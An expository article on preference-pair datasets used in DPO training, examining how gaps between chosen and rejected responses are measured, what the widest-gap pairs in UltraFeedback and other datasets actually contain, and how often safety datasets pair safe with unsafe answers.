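# What high-contrast preference pairs contain and what models learn from them

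## Preference pairs and how the gap between two responses is measured

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). Developers train language models on thousands of these pairs, usually late in development, to make the models' answers more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. Depending on the dataset, either people or a language model decides which response is better.

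The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) include an example whose prompt asks for a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, under d, e, f and g. The other uses capital letters and recommends physical exercise, claiming that it makes the body give off more oxygen, when in fact it makes the body consume more. The guidelines grade the first response "much better" than the second, which is the top of a three-step scale.

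The rejected response in this pair is wrong, but it is fluent, stays on topic and has four items. A common worry is that in most pairs with a very wide gap, the worse response is instead cut off, garbled or about something else, so a model trained on them learns surface competence and nothing about values. Testing this takes some care, because "wide" has several meanings and the most common way of training on pairs doesn't directly use the size of the gap.

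### From pairs to a training signal

Training on preference pairs normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y as a reply to prompt x. This makes the example responses more likely. SFT doesn't show the model any worse responses for comparison, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

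Pairs supply that signal. The older way of using them starts with a reward model, a model that gives each response a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction of which response a judge will prefer. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it reads:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

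The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log of this probability over the dataset. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

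Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, here written π₀. The derivation begins with the language model that would be optimal for a given reward under that penalty. Its probabilities are

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

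where β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The awkward quantity Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the difference. What remains is the implicit reward:

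h(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

It is positive for a response that has become likelier than it was under the reference model and negative for one that has become less likely. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the implicit-reward margin, or implicit margin.

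### Only the order of the responses enters the loss

The DPO loss is calculated from two texts, two models and a constant, and does not include a rating, so changing a label from "slightly better" to "much better" does not change the loss. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) also observe, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, that the standard objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

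The size of each training step tells the same story. For one pair, the step that lowers the loss points along

β · w · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ], with w = σ( h(x, y⁻) − h(x, y⁺) )

Here ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the weight factor w scales the update. Before the first training step, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is β log 1, which is 0. Every pair therefore has an implicit margin of 0 and a weight factor of 0.5, however large its labelled gap.

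After that, w depends on how far the model has already moved on the pair. It is 0.27 at an implicit margin of 1, 0.12 at 2, and about 0.018 at 4, which is a twenty-eighth of its starting value. If the model has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −4, w is 0.98. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

A margin of 4 may amount to very little change per word. With β = 0.1, it requires the log-probabilities of the two responses to move apart by 40. If each response is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), a shift of 0.1 per token is enough, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. This changes each token's probability by about 10 per cent.

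So the labelled gap has to act indirectly. Developers use it to decide which pairs go into the training set, and pairs with wide gaps contain different texts from pairs with narrow ones. If two responses open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms in the formula's bracket and cancel, so the update comes from where the responses differ. They may differ in a surface cue, which is an easily learned feature, such as length or an opening phrase, that separates chosen from rejected but isn't the reason for the preference. Making that feature more likely may be enough to widen the implicit margin, which lowers the weight factor before the model has learned much else from the pair. This is an inference from the formula, and how often it happens depends on the data.

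Experiments confirm that the choice of pairs matters even when the loss ignores the gap, but their results differ on which pairs are best. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback, a large dataset with ratings by GPT-4, into three bands by the difference in ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each band and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each sample with ordinary DPO. Training on the widest band reduced the loss fastest and produced the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. *AIR* (2025) compares equal-sized groups with rating differences of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. The middle group scored on average 1.29 points higher than the narrow group and 5.42 points higher than the wide one. The datasets and scales differ, so neither result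 refutes the other. Each study used the same loss for all its groups, so the differences between groups had to come from the pairs.

Some variants of DPO include the strength of preference in the loss. Khorasani and colleagues build on a version that subtracts an amount from the implicit margin in proportion to the stated strength. If that amount is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the starting weights become 0.73 and 0.95 instead of being equal. For reward models, Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the whole loss by the strength, so that a "much better" pair counts three times. Their model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 91.5 for both the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the version that subtracts. The strength labels evidently contain useful information that standard DPO discards.

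### Four measures of the gap

A high-contrast pair is one whose gap is among the widest in its dataset, and that description means little until someone names the measure.

The rating gap is the simplest measure. Judges score each response separately, and the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. A common way to turn these scores into pairs is to take the response with the highest average as chosen and pick one of the other three at random as rejected. This produces many small gaps. Pang and colleagues found that about half the pairs differ by less than one point.

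Annotators can also compare the two responses directly and state how strong their preference is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or marked neither response as valid, but they could not declare a tie. The stated strengths correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90), and 93.4 per cent of the strong preferences went with a rating gap of 3 or 4 points on a five-point scale. However, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal ratings.

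These figures come from cleaned data. Agreement among the raw judgements was moderate (0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying votes, contested tasks and near-ties. The strength labels also vary with who gives them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor dataset in which one contractor's annotators handled the general, science and coding prompts and another's handled the multilingual prompts. The first group's verdicts cluster around "better", and the second group's cluster around a tie. The difference may come from how the contractors train people, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Either way, "much better" doesn't represent the same gap in every dataset.

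The reward margin uses a reward model instead of a judge and is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). It is easy to compute for millions of pairs, but its units are arbitrary. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, report average margins between 0.01 and 0.04 from a reward model called ArmoRM. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, rescaled scores from the same reward model and report margins of 6 or more for single pairs. A margin that is wide under one reward model also may not be wide under another. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, chose pairs from several responses to maximize the margin under one strong reward model, but a second reward model with similar benchmark results gave many of those pairs small margins.

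The implicit margin is calculated from a language model's own probabilities. It is 0 for every pair at the start of DPO, so sorting pairs by it requires training a model first. Deng and colleagues trained small models on a sample of the data. Two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, gave similar implicit margins. On UltraFeedback, implicit margins agreed only weakly with reward margins, and some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative reward margins. A large implicit margin also doesn't prove that a pair is labeled correctly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a pair from Anthropic's helpfulness data that has a very large implicit margin, but whose labels look almost as if they had been swapped.

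A pair that Huang and colleagues print in full shows how far the measures can diverge. The prompt contains the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the plot doesn't contain the answer. The chosen response is "Impis". The rejected response correctly explains that the plot does not name the soldiers and gives "No answer". The reward model scored the chosen response at 11.2 and the rejected one at 5.0, a reward margin of 6.2 in favour of the wrong answer.

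The language model instead gave the correct reply a higher probability. Because the implicit reward is zero at the start of training, Huang and colleagues substituted a constant times the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. This came to −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct reply, a margin of −5.5. An annotator who followed the HelpSteer2 guidelines would presumably also have strongly preferred the correct reply, because those guidelines reserve "much better" for cases such as one correct answer against one incorrect one. By reward margin this is a high-contrast pair, but the rejected response is complete, relevant and correct.

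### What a wide gap can consist of

The worry comes from responses that fail in basic ways, such as stopping mid-sentence, repeating themselves, or answering a question nobody asked. These responses lack surface competence, which is the ability to produce fluent, complete, on-topic and well-formatted answers, whatever values those answers express. A model could learn to avoid such failures and still hold any opinions.

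The response that recommends exercise as a source of oxygen is competently written but gets the biology wrong. Differences in style can also widen a gap, and they often come mixed with differences in content. In another pair from Huang and colleagues, the question is whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, to be answered with 0 for false or 1 for true. The chosen response gives 0 and adds two sentences of explanation, while the rejected one gives only the digit 1. The reward margin is 6.9, but we can't tell from that number how much of it comes from the answer and how much from the explanation. Huang and Goyal count differences of style between answers to a factual question as noise, so they relate the reward margin to the total distance between the two texts.

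The two responses may also express different values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies values through the stances that models take on questions that call for judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Two well-written replies, one for and one against, could earn identical ratings, so their rating gap would be zero, but their value gap, the difference in the positions they take, would be as large as possible. A clear recipe paired with a garbled one would have a large rating gap and no value gap.

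Annotation rules make the widest gaps more likely to reflect differences in quality than in values. The HelpSteer2 guidelines rank instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and they allow "much better" for major differences in readability alone. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts before annotation, and their guidelines told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Two capable responses to such prompts might well differ over what a model should do. But quality and values are not entirely separate. The HelpSteer2 guidelines also favour responses that admit uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and UltraFeedback includes a rating for honesty. The correct reply in the *Zulu Dawn* pair both follows an instruction and avoids claiming more than the text supports.

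A higher score on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 can't show what a model learned from high-contrast preference pairs, because the judge compares answers for general quality and a model can improve on that measure without changing any of its stances. Determining whether a wide gap in quality comes with a difference in values requires examining both the pairs and models trained on them.

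## What the widest pairs in open datasets contain

Many experiments on the rating gap use UltraFeedback, so its widest pairs are worth checking for broken responses. Because of how its developers built the dataset, wide gaps are likely even if every response is fluent and complete.

### Why UltraFeedback has wide gaps

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the dataset was built. It has more than 60,000 prompts from public collections, including FLAN (language tasks written as instructions), Evol-Instruct (prompts that a language model rewrote to be harder) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The four responses to each prompt came from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 graded the responses and was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own.

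According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated the four responses together on individual qualities such as truthfulness, but scored overall quality one response at a time. The developers recommend rating responses together because comparing them with one another keeps the standards more consistent. Rating them together may also widen the gaps between scores, since a middling response could score lower next to an excellent one than on its own.

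Wide score gaps probably arise mainly because the datasets mix responses from different models. Suppose a response's score is the average score of the model that wrote it, plus a part that varies from one response to the next. Let s be the standard deviation of the varying part, and m the standard deviation of the models' averages. The score difference between two responses then has a standard deviation of √(2s²) if they come from the same model, and √(2s² + 2m²) if they come from two models picked at random.

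With the invented values s = 1 and m = 1.5, these come to 1.4 and 2.5 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, two responses from one model will be more than 5 points apart in about one in 2,500 pairs, and two responses from the mixed pool in about one in 20. This is only a sketch, since real scores stop at 10, but in it a wide gap doesn't require a broken response and can come from a model that writes clean sentences but knows very little.

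If this is right, the widest pairs mostly contain a chosen response from a strong model and a rejected one from a weak model. The strong models' habits, such as long explanations, would then appear mainly on the chosen side and become surface cues. Checking this would require counting which models wrote the rejected responses, and the published examples with the widest gaps don't name the models.

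### Five pairs from the wide end

Pang and colleagues ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs by rating gap and printed five from each end of the ranking. The five from the wide end have gaps of 7.5 or 8 points. They say that about half of all the pairs are less than one point apart, but by their own counts 18,653 pairs (31 per cent) are less than 1 point apart and 30,653 (half) are less than 1.5 points apart.

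One prompt tells the model to forget all prior prompts and respond with "OK". The chosen response, "OK", scored 10. The rejected response, a cheerful "Sure, I can do that" followed by an offer of help, scored 2. It is polite, grammatical and complete, but it fails because it ignores a simple instruction.

Another prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The answer is none, because chloroplasts are the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. The chosen response explains this and scored 10. The rejected response, which scored 2, is a well-formed sentence that wrongly states that hyenas have around 100 and that most animal cells contain chloroplasts.

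The other three pairs resemble the hyena pair:

- Asked how long a cat's egg takes to hatch, the rejected response gives two to three weeks (9 against 1).
- Asked for a rhino that lives in the air, the rejected response invents a species, "Pterocerceroid" (9.5 against 2).
- Asked whether a book or a pen is an animal, the rejected response calls both of them animals, mentions the pen twice and ends with "All three animal" (9 against 1).

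The answer about the pen comes closest to broken text because it is ungrammatical and repetitive, but it still addresses the question. Of the rejected responses, one ignores an instruction and four are factually wrong. None is empty, cut off or off topic.

All four wrong answers also accept a false premise in the question. A model could reduce its loss on these pairs by learning some biology, by learning to challenge odd questions, or just by learning to write more. The chosen response is longer in all four pairs (40 words against 20 for the hyenas, 42 against 7 for the rhino), though it is shorter in the "OK" pair (one word against 11). Challenging a false premise is also close to honesty, which GPT-4 rated separately, so these pairs aren't purely about competence either.

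Five pairs are too few to show what dominates the widest pairs. Even if Pang and colleagues had drawn them at random from that group, finding no broken response among the five would be compatible with a true share of broken responses of up to 45 per cent. At that share, five sound responses in a row would still turn up about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If the answer about the pen counts as broken, the limit rises to about 66 per cent.

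The five are also an odd selection. Each prompt is one short line, and no response is longer than a few sentences. Longer responses have more chances to loop or stop early. None of the five is a coding or debugging task, though Djuhera and colleagues found that such tasks make up about 13 per cent of UltraFeedback.

Pang and colleagues measured the distance between the two responses in each pair using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things end up close together. Across the whole dataset, this distance was negatively correlated with the rating gap, so responses in wide-gap pairs tended to be closer together. This is evidence against wide gaps coming mainly from garbled or off-topic rejections, which should tend to lie further from the chosen responses.

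Pang and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and suggest that a flaw in the embedding model may explain it. Another possible explanation, based on the printed examples, is that embeddings may not capture truth well. The two answers about hyenas share much of their vocabulary and differ mainly in whether they are true. Either way, off-topic responses are unlikely to be the main source of wide gaps in UltraFeedback. They could still account for a minority of those gaps, because a few thousand broken responses among 61,000 pairs might barely affect the correlation.

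The printed pair whose responses differ most clearly in character is at the narrow end of the ranking by rating gap. In reply to "Hello! How have you been?", one response explains that an AI doesn't have feelings and the other says it is doing well. GPT-4 gave both a 7, although they present the model as two different kinds of thing.

### Checking five datasets with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues used models rather than people to annotate every pair in five open datasets. They used Magpie, a framework in which language models generate and label training data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each prompt to one of 12 types of task and graded its difficulty and quality. A reward model called FsfairX then scored both responses, and they checked whether the chosen one had the higher score and by how much. These annotations describe the prompts but reduce the quality of each response to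 a single number.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the pairs | Spread of reward margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | More than seven smaller datasets, including UltraFeedback | Broad, with many large positive margins |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | A mixture of open datasets, with a minimum score for chosen responses | Broad, with many large positive margins |
| UltraFeedback | More than 60,000 prompts | Responses from 17 models, scores from GPT-4 | Broad, with many large positive margins |
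| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings, averaged into one score per response | Clustered around zero |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | More than 55,000 pairs | Working code against a version with planted bugs | Some large positive margins, but also many small ones |

The last column describes histogram shapes. FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to detect.

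The reward model disagrees with the labels on 20 to 30 per cent of pairs, but most of these may be pairs with narrow rating gaps. Half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a rating gap below 1.5 points. If the reward model ranked the responses at random on that half and always matched the label on the other half, it would disagree with the labels on 25 per cent of all pairs. The published rate is therefore compatible with almost no disagreement about the widest pairs, though it doesn't prove this. Rating gaps and reward margins also rise together in Pang and colleagues' data.

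The labels are also uncertain. Djuhera and colleagues point out that human judges agreed with UltraFeedback's preferences only 59 to 68 per cent of the time, and that GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 6.09 per cent of samples from UltraFeedback and 3.58 per cent from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. These rates are much lower than 20 to 30 per cent, but they measure something different, because a reward model can reverse the order of two nearly equal responses without either rating being clearly wrong.

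FsfairX is a less independent check than Djuhera and colleagues suggest, because its training data included UltraFeedback. TuluDPO also contains UltraFeedback pairs. This overlap probably raised the agreement on those two datasets, if it had any effect. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, from the Skywork family. The overall distributions were similar, but the Skywork model gave larger positive margins and more strongly negative ones, so here too the choice of reward model probably affects which pairs fall in the widest group.

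As with the pair about Tabasco sauce, a margin doesn't show what produced it. Code-Preference-Pairs allows a partial check because its construction is known. The chosen version of the code works and has explanatory comments, while the rejected version has planted bugs and no comments identifying them. Djuhera and colleagues had to read the code to find that margins are small when the two versions work identically and differ only in their comments, which suggests that the bugs affect the margin more than the comments do.

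The scores also depend on the prompt. Rejected responses to clear, difficult prompts received higher rewards on average than those to poor or easy ones. A low score may therefore partly reflect a vague prompt, and does not by itself show that the response is broken text.

The prompt labels give a rough idea of how often paired responses in these datasets could differ in values. Requests for information make up 49 per cent of UltraFeedback and 51 per cent of HelpSteer2, while requests for advice make up 4 and 7 per cent. A safety classifier rated 95 to 98 per cent of the samples in the five datasets as safe. Two responses to a request for information can still differ in values, for example if the question concerns a political dispute. But pairs that differ mainly over harm or personal advice are probably a small minority.

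### What filtering by these labels achieved

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build the UltraMix dataset. They started with pairs that had a good or excellent prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one. They then dropped pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter for its dataset, except in the code dataset, where they kept only the top fifth. They also removed duplicate prompts.

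This first version did worse than TuluDPO on tests of coding and instruction-following, so they added 17,000 pairs about mathematics and code, then 3,000 that called for information or reasoning. The final dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than TuluDPO, and 81 per cent of them come from TuluDPO.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.04 over 14 benchmarks after DPO on UltraMix, 53.96 after DPO on TuluDPO, and 50.09 after SFT alone. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 62.05 with UltraMix and 59.56 with TuluDPO. The gain came from combining filters. On Llama, filtering only by the reward model's ranking of the responses gave 51.74 and filtering only by prompt quality gave 53.29, both below TuluDPO. Selecting only for wide reward margins gave 54.00, about the same as TuluDPO.

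When Djuhera and colleagues kept each dataset separate, it helped to remove the pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. On Llama, this raised the average score from 51.39 to 52.85 for UltraFeedback and from 53.96 to 54.94 for TuluDPO. Oddly, the same filter did badly on the combined data, possibly because the mixture had a poor balance of tasks without the other filters.

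The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction-following, mathematics and code, and none requires a model to take a position on a question of values. The closest is TruthfulQA, where UltraMix produced its largest gain on Llama, from 56.78 to 63.32. UltraFeedback includes some prompts from TruthfulQA, so the training data and the test may overlap. Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because training on UltraFeedback by itself gave only 50.26.

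### When the chosen response is the broken one

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prints two pairs in which the chosen response contains broken text. The worry about high-contrast pairs is based on the assumption that any such text is in the rejected response.

In the first, the prompt describes a South Korean historical film, *The Concubine*, and asks for its category as a number from 1 to 14 with no other text. The right answer is 13, for film. Both responses give 13 and a brief explanation. The rejected response ends there, but the chosen response goes on to make up and solve a problem about the Harvard Graduate School of Education, followed by more invented problems, several of which it gets wrong. The prompt contained a worked example in the same format, and the model seems to have continued the pattern.

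The second pair is similar. The task is to pick out a noun phrase from a sentence about a man who lifts a boy onto his shoulders. Both responses begin with "the man's shoulders". The rejected one adds an unnecessary alternative in brackets and stops, while the chosen one continues with text about a singer, a professor and an elephant in a circus.

Cao and colleagues found these pairs with a method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct. It combines p, the probability that the current model gives to the labelled order, with η, the estimated reliability of whoever supplied the labels:

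w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

The film pair had a w of 0.037 and the shoulders pair 0.011. Cao and colleagues set η to 0.9 at the start and update it during training. If it were still 0.9, a w of 0.037 would mean the model gave the labelled order a probability of about 0.004, which in DPO corresponds to an implicit margin of about −5.5. A low w shows only that the model gives the labelled order a very low probability, and the model could be wrong. For these two pairs, reading the responses shows that the model is right and the labels are wrong.

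The film pair would be especially harmful in DPO training. The two responses are identical through the number and most of the explanation, so the shared opening cancels out of the update. Almost all of the text that DPO would then make more likely is the run of invented problems. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to keep writing after it had answered the question.

The responses in both pairs are on-policy, generated by the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model being trained. Only the prompts are from UltraFeedback. Cao and colleagues don't give the size of either gap, so the pairs may not be high-contrast, and two examples can't show how common the problem is. They do show that a count of broken text has to include the chosen responses. A count of factual errors has to include them too, since a reward model favoured a wrong answer by a wide margin in the *Zulu Dawn* pair.

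### How to count the rejections

Neither Pang and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues sort wide-gap rejections by kind. That takes people who read a random sample of pairs and give each rejected response a code. Ten codes would cover the possibilities that matter for the worry:

| Code | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or garbled | No text, or text that makes no sense | A string of stray symbols |
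| Repetitive | The same words or sentences again and again, with nothing added | A paragraph that loops until the length limit |
| Cut off | The text stops before it has answered | A recipe that ends halfway through a step |
| Off topic | An answer to a question that nobody asked | Invented problems after the film's category |
| Instruction ignored | Fluent and relevant, but breaks an explicit instruction | An offer of help where the prompt wanted "OK" |
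| Factually wrong | The central claim is false | Hyenas with 100 chloroplasts |
| Needless refusal | Declines a harmless request | Won't explain how vaccines work |
| Harmful | Gives help or advice that could hurt someone | A plan for a burglary |
| Style only | The same content in a different length, tone or layout | Identical code with and without comments |
| Different value | Takes another position on a question of judgement | For or against closing a border |

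Responses that are empty, garbled, repetitive, cut off or off topic lack surface competence and count as broken. A needless refusal or a harmful answer often reflects a difference in values as well, since it shows what a model will or won't do. Ignored instructions and factual errors fall between these two groups. They show a lack of ability even though the text is fluent, so a model that learns to avoid them has learned more than fluency.

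Many responses will fit several codes. The answer about the pen, for example, is wrong, ungrammatical and repetitive. Coders should record every code that applies, then mark the one that best explains the gap. To check their choice, they can imagine the response with only that fault repaired and ask whether the chosen response would still be much better. With its grammar repaired, the answer about the pen would still call a pen an animal, so its main code is "factually wrong".

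The coders shouldn't know which response was chosen or how the two were scored, because seeing a 1 out of 10 encourages them to look for serious faults. They should code both responses in each pair and note when the label looks reversed. They also need to read the text as the model receives it. Pang and colleagues limited the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens during training, so a long response that is complete in the dataset may be cut off in training.

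The sample must come from a defined group, such as the tenth of UltraFeedback with the largest rating gaps, which is about 6,100 pairs. If coders read 200 of these pairs, chosen at random, and found that 30 had a broken rejected response, the estimated share would be 30/200, or 15 per cent. The standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. This result would be consistent with a true share between 10 and 20 per cent, but not with the claim that most of the widest pairs have a broken rejected response.

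Rare codes need larger samples. If 4 of the 200 pairs differ mainly in values, the estimate is 2 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1 to 5 per cent. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs, so distinguishing 1 per cent from 3 per cent would take many more than 200.

Two people should code every pair independently, but their raw rate of agreement can mislead. If each coder calls 15 per cent of the responses broken, they will agree on 74.5 per cent of pairs by chance alone (0.15² + 0.85²). Agreement on 85 per cent is therefore only 41 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At that level, the coders would need sharper definitions before anyone relied on the shares.

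A second sample, from pairs with middling gaps, would show whether broken responses are related to the width of the gap. Suppose 10 of 200 middling pairs, or 5 per cent, have a broken rejected response. That is 10 percentage points lower than the share in the widest pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so broken text would be more common in pairs with wide gaps. If the two shares were about equal, broken responses would be a problem across the dataset, and selecting for high contrast wouldn't make it worse.

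If 15 per cent of the pairs had garbled rejections, those pairs would still matter for training, because they would carry 15 per cent of the total weight at the start of DPO. That share would probably shrink as the model learned to make garbled text less likely.

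## How often safety datasets pair a safe answer with an unsafe one

Pairs that differ mainly in values seem to be rare in general-purpose datasets. In such a pair, one response might refuse to help with a crime and the other comply, with both equally fluent, complete and on topic. Two widely used safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, also contain far fewer of these pairs than their purpose suggests, partly because "chosen" doesn't mean "safe" in either of them.

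### What "chosen" means in the two datasets

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Peking University with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Models from the Llama family wrote the answers. Each answer has a safety label, which covers 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The label applies to the answer rather than the question, so an exchange with a harmful prompt still counts as safe if the answer doesn't enable the harm (*CourtGuard*, 2026).

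Annotators also compared answers to the same prompt, often judging separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. The harm judgment is relative, so if both answers assist with a crime, the chosen response is the one that assists less.

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,800 training pairs. Crowdworkers talked to a model and picked between its replies. In the helpfulness part, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), they picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which steered the conversation toward further harm. The published pairs reverse the harmlessness choices, so the less harmful reply is marked as chosen. A rejected reply may therefore be less helpful or more harmful, depending on which part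 it comes from.

HH-RLHF doesn't record how strong each preference was, so nobody can use rating gaps to find its highest-contrast pairs. Researchers have instead counted how often it pairs a safe response with an unsafe one.

### Four combinations of safe and unsafe

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted training pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

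It judged 82.2 per cent of the 43,452 chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe, and 87.2 per cent of the 49,388 rejected responses in HH-RLHF to be safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8 per cent) had the combination that Kumar and colleagues wanted. The shares of the other combinations follow from their figures by subtraction:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
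|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

By Kumar and colleagues' own figures, the safety labels are inverted in only about 0.3 per cent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, although they describe the dataset's labels as effectively inverted. In nearly all the pairs with an unsafe chosen response, the rejected response is unsafe too, and the chosen one may well be the less harmful of the two. In their example, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal fuel. The chosen response goes along with the request and the rejected one asks whether anything would actually help, so neither refuses. DPO on such pairs might teach a model to prefer less harmful responses, but it gives the model no examples of safe ones.

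Most HH-RLHF pairs contain two safe responses, as one would expect if many of the prompts are ordinary requests. The two responses also look much alike. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length is at most a weak surface cue. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to play a prank on a schoolmate, and it isn't obvious which response is worse. The chosen one suggests tricking the victim out of a valuable possession, while the rejected one suggests something humiliating.

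### How far to trust the judge

Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human labels on 200 responses, 100 it had labeled safe and 100 it had labeled unsafe. It was wrong about 13 of the "safe" responses and one of the "unsafe" ones. These responses came from models answering harmful test prompts, not from the two datasets, so its error rates on the datasets may differ.

If they did, the share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would rise from 82.2 to about 84 per cent, and the share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF would fall from 87.2 to about 76 per cent. HH-RLHF would then have more safe-against-unsafe pairs than the filter found, but also more inverted ones. About 1,400 of the 10,931 pairs that passed the filter would have an unsafe chosen response. The true effect on HH-RLHF is probably smaller, because a judge is less likely to miss harm in a reply about cooking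 than in a reply to a request for malware.

An answer's safety label depends on the policy applied as well as the judge's accuracy. When *CourtGuard* applied stricter rules to PKU-SafeRLHF, some labels changed, mainly on borderline answers that gave facts relevant to a harm in a neutral tone. GPT-4o-mini's policy names four areas, while the dataset's own labels cover 19 categories, including economic crime, so the two could disagree on whether an answer that assists with fraud is unsafe.

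### Contradictions between neighbouring pairs

A pair can also have a clear value gap but the wrong label. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF for such errors. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to every possible group of other players. Here the players are preference pairs shown to a language model as worked examples. Fifteen examples can form 32,768 groups, so Song and colleagues measured only what each example adds on its own.

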